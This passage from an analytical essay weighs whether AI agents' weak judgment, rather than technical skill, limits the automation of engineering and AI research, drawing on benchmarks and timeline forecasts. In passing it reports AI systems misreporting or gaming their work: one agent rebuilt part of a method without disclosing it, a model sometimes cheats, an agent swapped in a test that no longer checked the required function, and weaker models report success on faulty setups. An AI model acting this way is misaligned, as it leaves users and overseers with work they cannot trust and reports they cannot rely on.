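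Some failures in InnovationEval don't look like cheating. The SDPO paper was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still didn't match its results. GPT-6 Astra did best by rebuilding part of the method without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and abandoned it after several bad experiments, although the method works. So coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle. Fable 5's result also needs some caution, because *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* notes that Anthropic deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research.

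The companies' own system cards mention both kinds of weakness. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview includes the staff complaints about taste, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 Sol reports that the model sometimes cheats (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). But The Decoder reports that Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly underspecified prompt. Such an agent can evidently work from a vague request, at least in a technical field where it can measure its progress.

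### A small model that learned to design rockets

Most of these failures come from very large models. In *LLMs for Engineering*, Simonds (2025) trained a small model with RL, and it outperformed larger models and an experienced person. His benchmark, RocketBench, connects a language model to a flight simulator for high-powered model rockets. The model chooses more than two dozen settings, from the motor to the angle of the fins, and the simulator calculates the flight. The two tasks are to reach an altitude of 3,048 meters (10,000 feet) and to land as close as possible to a point about 5.7 kilometers away.

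The score for the altitude task is

score = 0.5·A + 0.15·C + 0.15·L + 0.1·D + 0.1·S

A measures how close the rocket gets to the target altitude, C how cheap it is, L how gently it lands and D how little it drifts sideways. Each ranges from 0 to 1. S is 1 if the rocket holds together and 0 if it breaks. The table shows scores out of 100. The person had several years of experience in university rocket competitions.

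| Task | Best large model | Person | 7-billion-parameter model after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target altitude | 75.7 (Claude 3.7) | 76.6 | 80.0 |
| Precision landing | 71.8 (o1) | 91.6 | 95.6 |

The large models started with useful knowledge. On the altitude task, the first designs from Claude 3.7 and o1 scored 63 and 64, while the person's first design scored 44. But the person learned faster from the simulator and reached 76.6 on the fifth design. Claude 3.7 came close to that score but never passed it, even with 30 attempts.

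Simonds then trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, using the simulator's score as the reward. It needed about 3,000 simulations to beat the person. Comparing the best designs favors the trained model, because the person had only ten attempts. But the model's average score rose from 19 to 76 on the altitude task, about equal to the person's best, and from 2 to 94 on the landing task, above the person's best.

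A small model with RL therefore beat much larger models that had no practice with the simulator. This doesn't count heavily against the scale claim, because designing these rockets didn't take much common sense. Simonds had already settled most of the questions that need judgment when setting the scoring rules, using rough estimates of what real competitions reward. A rocket that breaks in flight loses 10 points, the same as one that misses its target altitude by 610 meters. Landing at 10 meters per second instead of 5 loses 3 points, the same as spending another $200. Carrying a payload earns no points, even though the model chooses the payload's mass. An engineer might well ask what the rocket is for, or refuse to accept such a modest penalty for breaking up.

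The prompt also supplied the exact code for the score, a list of seven motors, some of the design rules and a complete example. The model still had to search for good settings, and the reward suited that search well. A rocket that lands one kilometer from the target scores higher than one that lands three kilometers away, so the model could learn from failed designs without needing a rare success first. Simonds trained and scored the model on the same two tasks, so it is unclear whether it improved at any other kind of engineering.

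RocketBench is still a counterexample to a broad version of the dependence claim. When people can build a good simulator and agree on a score, a model can do useful engineering with little judgment of its own. Simonds considers building simulators and suitable rewards the main obstacles to using the method more widely.

### Who decides what to test?

A harder test gives the model a simulator but lets it decide what to check. *Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 46 kinds of mechanical device, including clamps, door latches and alarm clocks. Each request described what a device should do, and the agent had to design the parts and show in a physics simulation that the device worked. The table shows how many of the 46 devices passed an independent final test.

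| What the agent received | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements only | 1 | 3 |
| Requirements and a simulator | 8 | 10 |
| Tests of every required function, with only pass or fail reported | 0 | 8 |
| The same tests, with details of what went wrong | 22 | 19 |

In the first two rows, the agents chose their own tests, often badly. GPT-6 Astra ran an alarm clock's timekeeping mechanism for ten simulated minutes and tested the striker separately. It never tested setting the alarm, letting it go off and stopping it while the clock kept time. In the finished design, the hour wheel collided with the alarm lever. When Grok's test of a ratchet screwdriver under load didn't run properly, it switched to a short test that no longer checked whether the tool could drive a screw.

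In the last two rows, the researchers had written a general test for each function in advance, and a second agent adapted it to the design. Moving from the simulator alone to the full set of tests and details raised Astra's total from 8 to 22. Part of that gain comes from deciding what to test, which takes judgment. But the pass-or-fail results show that the details were also essential, although Astra's zero partly reflects cases where it submitted its work before testing was complete.

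Even when given the tests, Astra still failed on 24 devices, and Fable 5.1, the strongest model in the study, solved only five of the 15 most complex ones. All four models did worst on devices whose parts have to catch, slide or release. These failures seem to come more from weak physical reasoning and technical skill than from poor priorities. So in mechanical design, unlike in the research projects, agents seem to lack technical skill as well as good priorities.

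Results were more encouraging for a medical stent, a small magnesium tube that a balloon expands inside an artery. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to reduce the strain in the stent. The design had about 1,650 adjustable values, and each simulation took about two hours. With a limit of 15 simulations, Astra lowered the main measure of strain by 32%, for $19 in model calls. Tosca, an industrial optimization program, lowered it by about 10% with the same number of simulations.

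Astra used its budget sensibly. It tried broad design changes first, gave whole groups of bends the same shape, and corrected individual bends only at the end. Greenblatt's research task, by contrast, involved continual small adjustments. To check whether Astra was using the results, the researchers shuffled the strain figures among the bends. Astra then changed the wrong bends, as it would if it were relying on those figures. It had no RL on this particular stent, so its useful sense of how to proceed must have come from earlier training.

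People had nevertheless decided what a good stent was. Their instructions specified which measure of strain to reduce, and limited how much metal the stent could use and how far it could shorten. A person also set up the simulation, because weaker language models accept faulty setups and report success. Starostina and colleagues checked one of Astra's earlier designs in a more complete simulation that includes crimping the stent before it expands. The design had looked 25% better than the original stent on the simplified test's measure, but its strain was only 14% lower in the fuller simulation.

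Other tests of physical engineering have similar gaps. *CADEngBench* (2026) checks designs and stress calculations, but some of the computer models it draws on lack full information about materials, operating conditions or the designer's intent. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) uses 50 written briefs, drawn from a collection that includes patents, spacecraft standards and rules for steel buildings. A program can check whether a design meets its brief, but not whether the requirements in the brief are the right ones.

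The nearest evidence on electrical engineering is *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), whose benchmark covers 11 fields, including chip and hardware design. The best model scored only 12% when it came out in November. That score averages results from fields as different as finance and biology, so it may be a poor guide to skill with circuits. In a later round, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering.

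### Do agents only lack context?

Some apparent failures of judgment may come from missing information. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, ezyang gives the example of asking an agent for a simple calculator program. An automated test suite and a crash-reporting system would be absurd if the user wants a short script, but leaving out the tests would be negligent if a company plans to release the program. The request is the same in both cases, so the agent cannot work out which one applies by common sense alone.

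A senior engineer who joins a company learns what they need to know by reading code and documents, asking questions and doing small jobs first. ezyang considers three ways for a model to get the same knowledge. Someone could write it all into the prompt, but would have to repeat this for every project. The model could follow general instructions for gathering it, though some of the information exists only in people's heads. Or the model could keep learning on the job, which takes time because some lessons come only after a product is released.

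Results on private code fit this explanation. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses ten tasks from companies' own software, such as calculating taxes correctly or moving customers to a new system. Each company has its own rules and ways of writing code. The best model, Fable 5.1, solved 38.8%, far below top models' scores on public repair problems. But models may have seen solutions to public problems during training, so missing context is only one possible reason for the gap.

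Missing information can't explain the clearest mistakes in the other trials. GPT-6 Astra needed no information about Epoch AI to suspect its own token limit. The research agents could check their remaining time and money at any point, and their reviewers had told them what was wrong. In Greenblatt's projects, someone who knew little about the work could often spot the error at once, so the agent probably wasn't missing some obscure fact.

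Epoch AI's test only partly answers the objection. Its models started with the information a new employee would have, but they couldn't ask questions, which is how a new employee learns much of the rest. A fairer test would let agents consult a colleague and would record their questions. If an agent asked good questions and then did good work, that would support ezyang's explanation. If it never asked, or asked and still spent its effort refining the wrong thing, missing context would be a less convincing explanation.

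The two explanations also overlap, because noticing that you lack information is part of common sense. The engineer at the online shop found the flaw in the speed test only because the result bothered her enough to investigate. A scaffold that gives an agent access to every file and every colleague won't help if the agent sees no reason to consult them.

Agents may also fail to look simply because nobody asked them to. ezyang points out that developers build assistants to follow instructions, and that users would be surprised if a coding agent began asking about the company's priorities for the next six months. An agent trained for that role might approve the shop's speed test without questioning it. Different instructions or rewards could change that habit, perhaps without a larger base model.

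## From common sense to forecasts of engineering automation

In most of the trials on real work, agents had more technical skill than sense of what to do with it. Some forecasters expect this weakness to decide when AI can take over engineering completely, because they think only pretraining can fix it. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. RL can supply technical skill wherever a program can check the result.
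2. Complex projects also need judgment and prioritization.
3. Judgment and prioritization rest on common sense.
4. Common sense grows mainly with the scale of pretraining.
5. Therefore the pace of pretraining limits how soon AI can fully automate engineering.

Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, independently of the others, should give all four together only 41%.

### How well each premise holds up

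The claim that RL can teach checkable skills has the best support. Simonds's small model learned to design rockets better than an experienced person, and Greenblatt's agents did months of useful software work. In his spring 2026 article for Redwood Research, Greenblatt forecast the agents' time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that they complete with 50% success. He expected it to reach years to decades by the end of 2026 on fairly hard software work that is easy to check and needs no new ideas. He expected the horizon for 90% success to be only hours or days. He had once guessed that the 50% horizon on such work would be about four times as long as on METR's standard tests, but it turned out to be about 20 times as long, and he thought more than 100 times was plausible. Good tests don't guarantee skill, though. GPT-6 Astra failed on about half of the mechanical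 devices even when it had a test for every function.

Whether a project needs judgment depends on how easily the agent can undo a bad decision, so the second premise is true of only some projects.

Common sense is only part of an engineer's judgment. Anyone can see that a failing checkout page matters more than a slow search box, but much of that judgment comes from experience in one field. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, an August 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Greenblatt says that AI systems lack taste in the details of experiments, such as an intuition for which training approaches will work. Everyday knowledge doesn't supply that taste, and developers can train some of it directly by rewarding a model for good results on small experiments. Quiz results also suggest that common sense doesn't guarantee good judgment. The best models match the average person on SimpleBench, yet in November they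 still preferred their own work to better work by people at Epoch AI.

Larger models score better on most common-sense tests, but the evidence so far doesn't separate the effect of size from that of better text. Many failures on trick questions also happen because the model doesn't use knowledge it has. Pretraining can also improve without more computation. Greenblatt estimates that a lab using only GPT-3's training computation could now produce a model somewhat better than GPT-4. He credits most of the improvement in pretraining data to researchers learning which text to keep, and very little to spending on human experts. So even if common sense comes from pretraining, its progress needn't follow the growth in chips and power.

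The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that nothing else can substitute for judgment. This assumption is false for much software work, where repeated checking can take the place of judgment.

### How checking can replace judgment

Suppose a project takes 200 decisions and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time. The chance that it makes no error at all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. If the agent catches and repairs nine errors in ten, a decision leaves a lasting error only 0.1% of the time, and the chance that none remains is 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%. For n decisions with error rate e, of which the agent catches a share c, the chance is

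(1 − e · (1 − c))ⁿ

The table compares this agent with one that makes five times as many errors.

| Errors caught and repaired | Each decision right 99% of the time | Each decision right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | under 0.01% |
| Half | 37% | 0.6% |
| Nine in ten | 82% | 37% |
| 99 in 100 | 98% | 90% |

An agent with much worse judgment can therefore do better than a more careful one if it checks its work more thoroughly. The agent with worse judgment has a 90% chance of success if it catches 99% of its errors, while the careful agent has an 82% chance if it catches 90%. Greenblatt attributes his agents' success to constant testing, which kept most bad decisions from doing lasting harm. He also suggests having several AI systems write tests, and improving the tests as the work goes on, so that one misunderstanding doesn't ruin the project.

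Checking matters even more on long projects. If an agent makes one error per 100 decisions and repairs each error after an average of 20 further decisions, the project contains 0.2 errors on average at any moment and has about an 82% chance of containing none. Those figures are the same after 20,000 decisions as after 200. Without repairs, the project would almost certainly contain errors after 20,000 decisions. An agent that always notices and fixes its mistakes doesn't start failing at any particular task length, which is why Greenblatt thinks time horizons on easily checked work can grow faster than exponentially.

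The example treats all errors as independent and equally serious. A real project can succeed despite many small errors, and one bad early decision can cause dozens of later errors.

### Where checking fails

If the agent missed a tenth of its errors by bad luck, a second round of equally good checks would raise the 82% chance to 98%. But if the tests can't detect those errors at all, as the online shop's speed test couldn't detect slow replies to new queries, the chance stays at 82% however long the agent works. On a project of 2,000 decisions, it is only 14%. Having other models write more tests helps only if those tests cover something the first model's tests missed. The engineer at the shop solved the problem by doubting a test that had passed, so there is no easy substitute for judgment on errors of this kind.

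Expensive experiments cause a different problem. The agent learns about its mistakes but can't afford to try again. Suppose a large training run works only if a researcher gets 20 choices right, and that each run is a fresh attempt. The table shows the chance that at least one run works.

| Chance of getting each choice right | One run | Three runs | Thirty runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 32% | 98% |
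| 95% | 36% | 74% | nearly 100% |

Better judgment more than doubles the chance of success when there are only three runs, but hardly matters when there are thirty. For this reason, Greenblatt considers decisions about large experiments the least verifiable part of AI research. Companies that design chips have a similar problem, since each test version takes months to manufacture.

Labs partly avoid the problem by working at a smaller scale. Greenblatt thinks this is one reason models have grown less than people expected. From memory, he put the price of GPT-4's output at about $30 per million tokens and Mythos's at about $50, a small increase over three years. Other things affect prices, but if he is right, developers have sometimes chosen more attempts over a larger model.

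Some work has no test because nobody has decided what counts as success. All the tests of the shop's search box can pass while the checkout page loses orders, and the agent will never see an error message that would prompt it to work on something else. Some choices are also hard to reverse by the time their effects appear. Erdil and colleagues call these trapdoor decisions and count them among the things trainers can't yet grade. Greenblatt adds that some software is hard to build in small steps, including programs that run on many machines at once or depend heavily on algorithms.

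### What slow pretraining would cost in years

For these kinds of work, the pace of pretraining could matter a lot. Greenblatt's only figure for it is a guess that pretraining progresses "maybe 2-3x slower" than AI overall. Suppose that, at AI's overall pace, judgment would be good enough for full automation in two years, at the end of 2028. If all of the improvement had to come from pretraining, it would take four to six years, which is between the end of 2030 and the end of 2032.

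That range shrinks quickly if pretraining has to supply only part of the improvement. If half comes from RL on the job in question and from better use of what models know, supplying the other half through pretraining takes two to three years, and the delay is at most a year. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the word "mainly" in the fourth premise, and no experiment has measured how much of the improvement in judgment has to come from pretraining.

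Nor is the pace fixed, since Greenblatt thought a large increase in training computation might speed it up in 2026.

For a while, people can also supply the judgment that agents lack. If 15 minutes of advice a day is enough to keep an agent on course, as Greenblatt believes, a company could give AI most of an engineer's work long before it could do without engineers. Forecasts of when AI will do most engineering work could then be years earlier than forecasts of full automation.

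### Other explanations of what is missing

Mechanize, the company that Erdil and colleagues run, blames a shortage of data. It compares the situation in 2025 with trying to train GPT-4 on all the text that existed in 1980, which would not have been enough with any amount of computation. Mechanize plans to train a model first on records of professionals doing a job, so that the model succeeds often enough to earn rewards, and then with RL in detailed simulations of the job. The training environments of 2025 were crude by comparison. Most gave an agent no way to work in a team, and some of their office tools lacked basic features such as search.

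If they are right, judgment will improve as fast as companies can build good simulations, and the pace of pretraining will matter much less. Mechanize profits if developers believe this. In the August interview, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel cited a Business Insider report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for the company, and took the price as a sign of how much expert data matters. Greenblatt replied that AI companies spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on computation as on data. Patel answered that oil is only 1.5% of the economy, but the economy would still stop without it. Both points are fair, but Google might pay that much just for better coding, so neither shows whether such simulations teach judgment that transfers.

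Patel has argued since 2025 that the main thing missing is the ability to learn on the job. He told Greenblatt that a bright graduate put in charge of negotiations with Iran wouldn't know what to do, and that more intelligence wouldn't make up for the lack of experience. Greenblatt thinks a quick learner with time to practice and people to talk to would do fairly well, because most fields are shallow. In software, for example, he says a model can spend an hour on a large program and understand it about as well as a person who has worked on it for a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. In early 2025, the equivalent was perhaps a day of a person's work. He expects RL to extend this if developers train models on many tasks that force them to work out an unfamiliar situation with limited resources. Learning on the job would then be another product of training.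 Patel doubts that this ability will carry over to running Google or persuading a president.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued in a November 2025 interview with Patel that models have a more basic fault, which is that they generalize dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who becomes excellent at competitive programming by practicing for 10,000 hours, but will probably have a less impressive career than a classmate who also did well after only 100 hours. On this view, adding more practice environments is like giving the first student more hours, and making models more like the second student requires a new way of learning. Poor generalization would explain why RL on mathematics did so little for everyday questions, but the narrowness of the training would also explain it.

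In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, recalls that people greet each new model as if it were the final breakthrough, but after a month or so it starts to feel dumb. The model catches up with people in some areas, and the areas where it has worse judgment or can't check itself become the bottleneck. This limits productivity even when the model writes code very quickly. If an engineer spends 80% of her time on work that AI can do instantly and 20% on decisions that it can't make, AI makes her at most five times as productive. Schulman says this cycle may repeat more often than people expect, but he doesn't claim that judgment never improves.

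In the same discussion, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra raised a related possibility, that models might become extremely good at everything people can put into a benchmark or training environment and still fall short in the real world. He thinks this is unlikely because RL already generalizes to some extent.

By August, Greenblatt was also fairly optimistic about transfer. He described it as okay so far, and found it hard to name any intellectual task on which models weren't improving. In spring he had thought that taste didn't generalize well between domains. Both can be true, because even poor transfer from a very large amount of training can add up to a visible gain. He pointed to the large improvement between GPT-4 and Mythos on tasks that are hard to verify, but developers changed pretraining, RL and nearly everything else between those models, so some of the improvement he credits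 to transfer may come from pretraining.

The table shows what these positions imply. Patel's date comes from a June 2025 essay. In August 2026, he said Greenblatt had made a pretty good case for a rapid speedup.

| Position | Date | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining limits judgment | About two to three times as long as AI's overall pace suggests | Whether judgment jumps after large pretraining runs and stalls between them |
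| Mechanize: richer RL environments | No year, but the whole software profession late, after much other office work | Whether training on many simulated jobs improves work on a job left out of the training |
| Patel: learning on the job | Even odds by 2032 for any office job | Whether an agent is more useful in its sixth month at a company than in its first |
| Sutskever: a new way of learning | 5 to 20 years from late 2025 | Whether models need far fewer examples to learn a new skill |
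| Schulman: repeated bottlenecks | None | Whether complaints about judgment return a month after each release |
| Greenblatt in August: RL transfers fairly well | About 2033 for beating people at every job | Whether work that is hard to verify improves after RL on work that is easy to verify |

Patel and a student, Jerry Han, are running an experiment that may help with the first row. They are training models with the best current methods on data from each year from 2019 to 2026, and with each year's methods on the best current data. The results should show how much of the progress came from better data and how much from better methods. Any large gain from either would be progress without more scale.

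### Automating AI research

The earliest forecasts are for automating AI research, and they don't apply directly to engineering in general. AI research suits RL unusually well. A developer can have a model train a tiny language model on eight chips and reward it for reaching a target sooner, or hide a subtle bug in a training program and reward the model for finding it. Researchers can also measure partial progress toward a goal such as halving the training time, and separate improvements usually add up. Companies are also trying hard to make their models good at AI research. Greenblatt judged in August that AI systems could already match mediocre researchers in the field, though he added that mediocre researchers aren't much help.

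The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), changed little except the method. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had lost confidence in forecasts based on time horizons, partly because nobody knows what time horizon would amount to automated coding. They preferred to track how much AI speeds up engineers. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, they will work five times as fast in a year and a half.

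The large change followed METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, which drew on internal data and interviews. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) converted this into a 1.7x speedup due to AI. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

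All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. That is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Their methods give dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028, and they warn that they published quickly and may have made modeling errors.

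The argument about common sense bears directly on this forecast, because one of the forecast's main methods extends the recent growth of "research taste" in a straight line and so assumes that taste keeps up with AI progress in general. METR's evidence can't confirm that assumption. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. We would expect rapid progress on those tasks even if judgment lagged. The estimate of the speedup also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check whether any of it concerned judgment.

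ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, estimates what a lag would cost. He adapts the AI Futures Project's model and splits research taste into two skills. One is choosing small experiments whose results hold up at large scale, which a lab can measure and train. The other is choosing measures that reflect what people actually want, which is hard to supervise and is what the engineer needed when she looked at the shop's speed test. The original model has taste improve by 3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. One standard deviation is about the distance from an average researcher to one who is better than 84% of colleagues. ronbodkin keeps that rate for the first skill and lowers it to 0.5 for the second.

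If this kind of judgment improves six times more slowly, AI that beats top experts at nearly everything arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. That 20-month delay is much shorter than multiplying the waiting time by six might suggest, because faster progress elsewhere partly makes up for the slower improvement in judgment. The rate of 0.5 is an assumption, and a rate near zero might delay the milestone much longer. Still, the result is evidence that a lag in judgment need not postpone automation by decades.

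The record of recent forecasts is a reason not to lean too far towards late dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters, AI experts and he himself had expected slower progress than occurred, while leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. But the comparison covers capabilities in general, so it doesn't show whether anyone underestimated progress in judgment.

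### From AI research to other engineering

Greenblatt's spring forecasts give separate dates for AI research and for the wider industrial economy. They use a milestone called parity, which AI reaches in a field when people would be better off losing all the human workers there than going back to the AI of 2020. He gave AI a 30% chance of reaching parity in AI research by the end of 2028, with a median of early 2031. His median for the wider milestone, which includes manufacturing, construction, mining, energy and hardware research, robotics and military work, was late 2034. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, expected similar milestones sooner, in early 2030 and mid-2032.

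In August, Greenblatt expected full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031. This is a slightly stronger milestone than parity, so his forecast had become a little more aggressive. Both sets of dates predate METR's report. Responding to that report in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

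The gap between two milestones' median dates can overstate the expected wait between them, because each milestone has some chance of taking a very long time, which pushes the later median further back. Greenblatt's median dates for parity in AI research and for AI that beats top experts at everything are about 3.5 years apart. But if AI research reaches parity before 2035, his median wait for the second milestone is about 1.75 years.

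The length of the wait depends on how easily an AI that is excellent at AI research could learn other fields. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the optimists' version, in which the AI invents a better way to learn and then picks up new fields mostly from synthetic data, with a small amount of human data or real-world use to check the results. Patel suspects that this last part will be the hardest, because nobody can put a successful business or a trade negotiation inside a training environment. Greenblatt expects skills to transfer better, and adds that AI could transform the economy without being good at politics if it were very good at designing chips, factories and robots.

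In those fields, much of the difficulty is in testing. Simulations can be slow and misleading. One of Astra's stent designs, for example, looked much less impressive in a fuller simulation. Some faults in a factory or power station appear only after years. Better AI could make simulations more accurate and run thousands of them at once, which would make more of this work easy to check. Until then, an agent designing a power station gets few attempts and has to judge which simulations to distrust.
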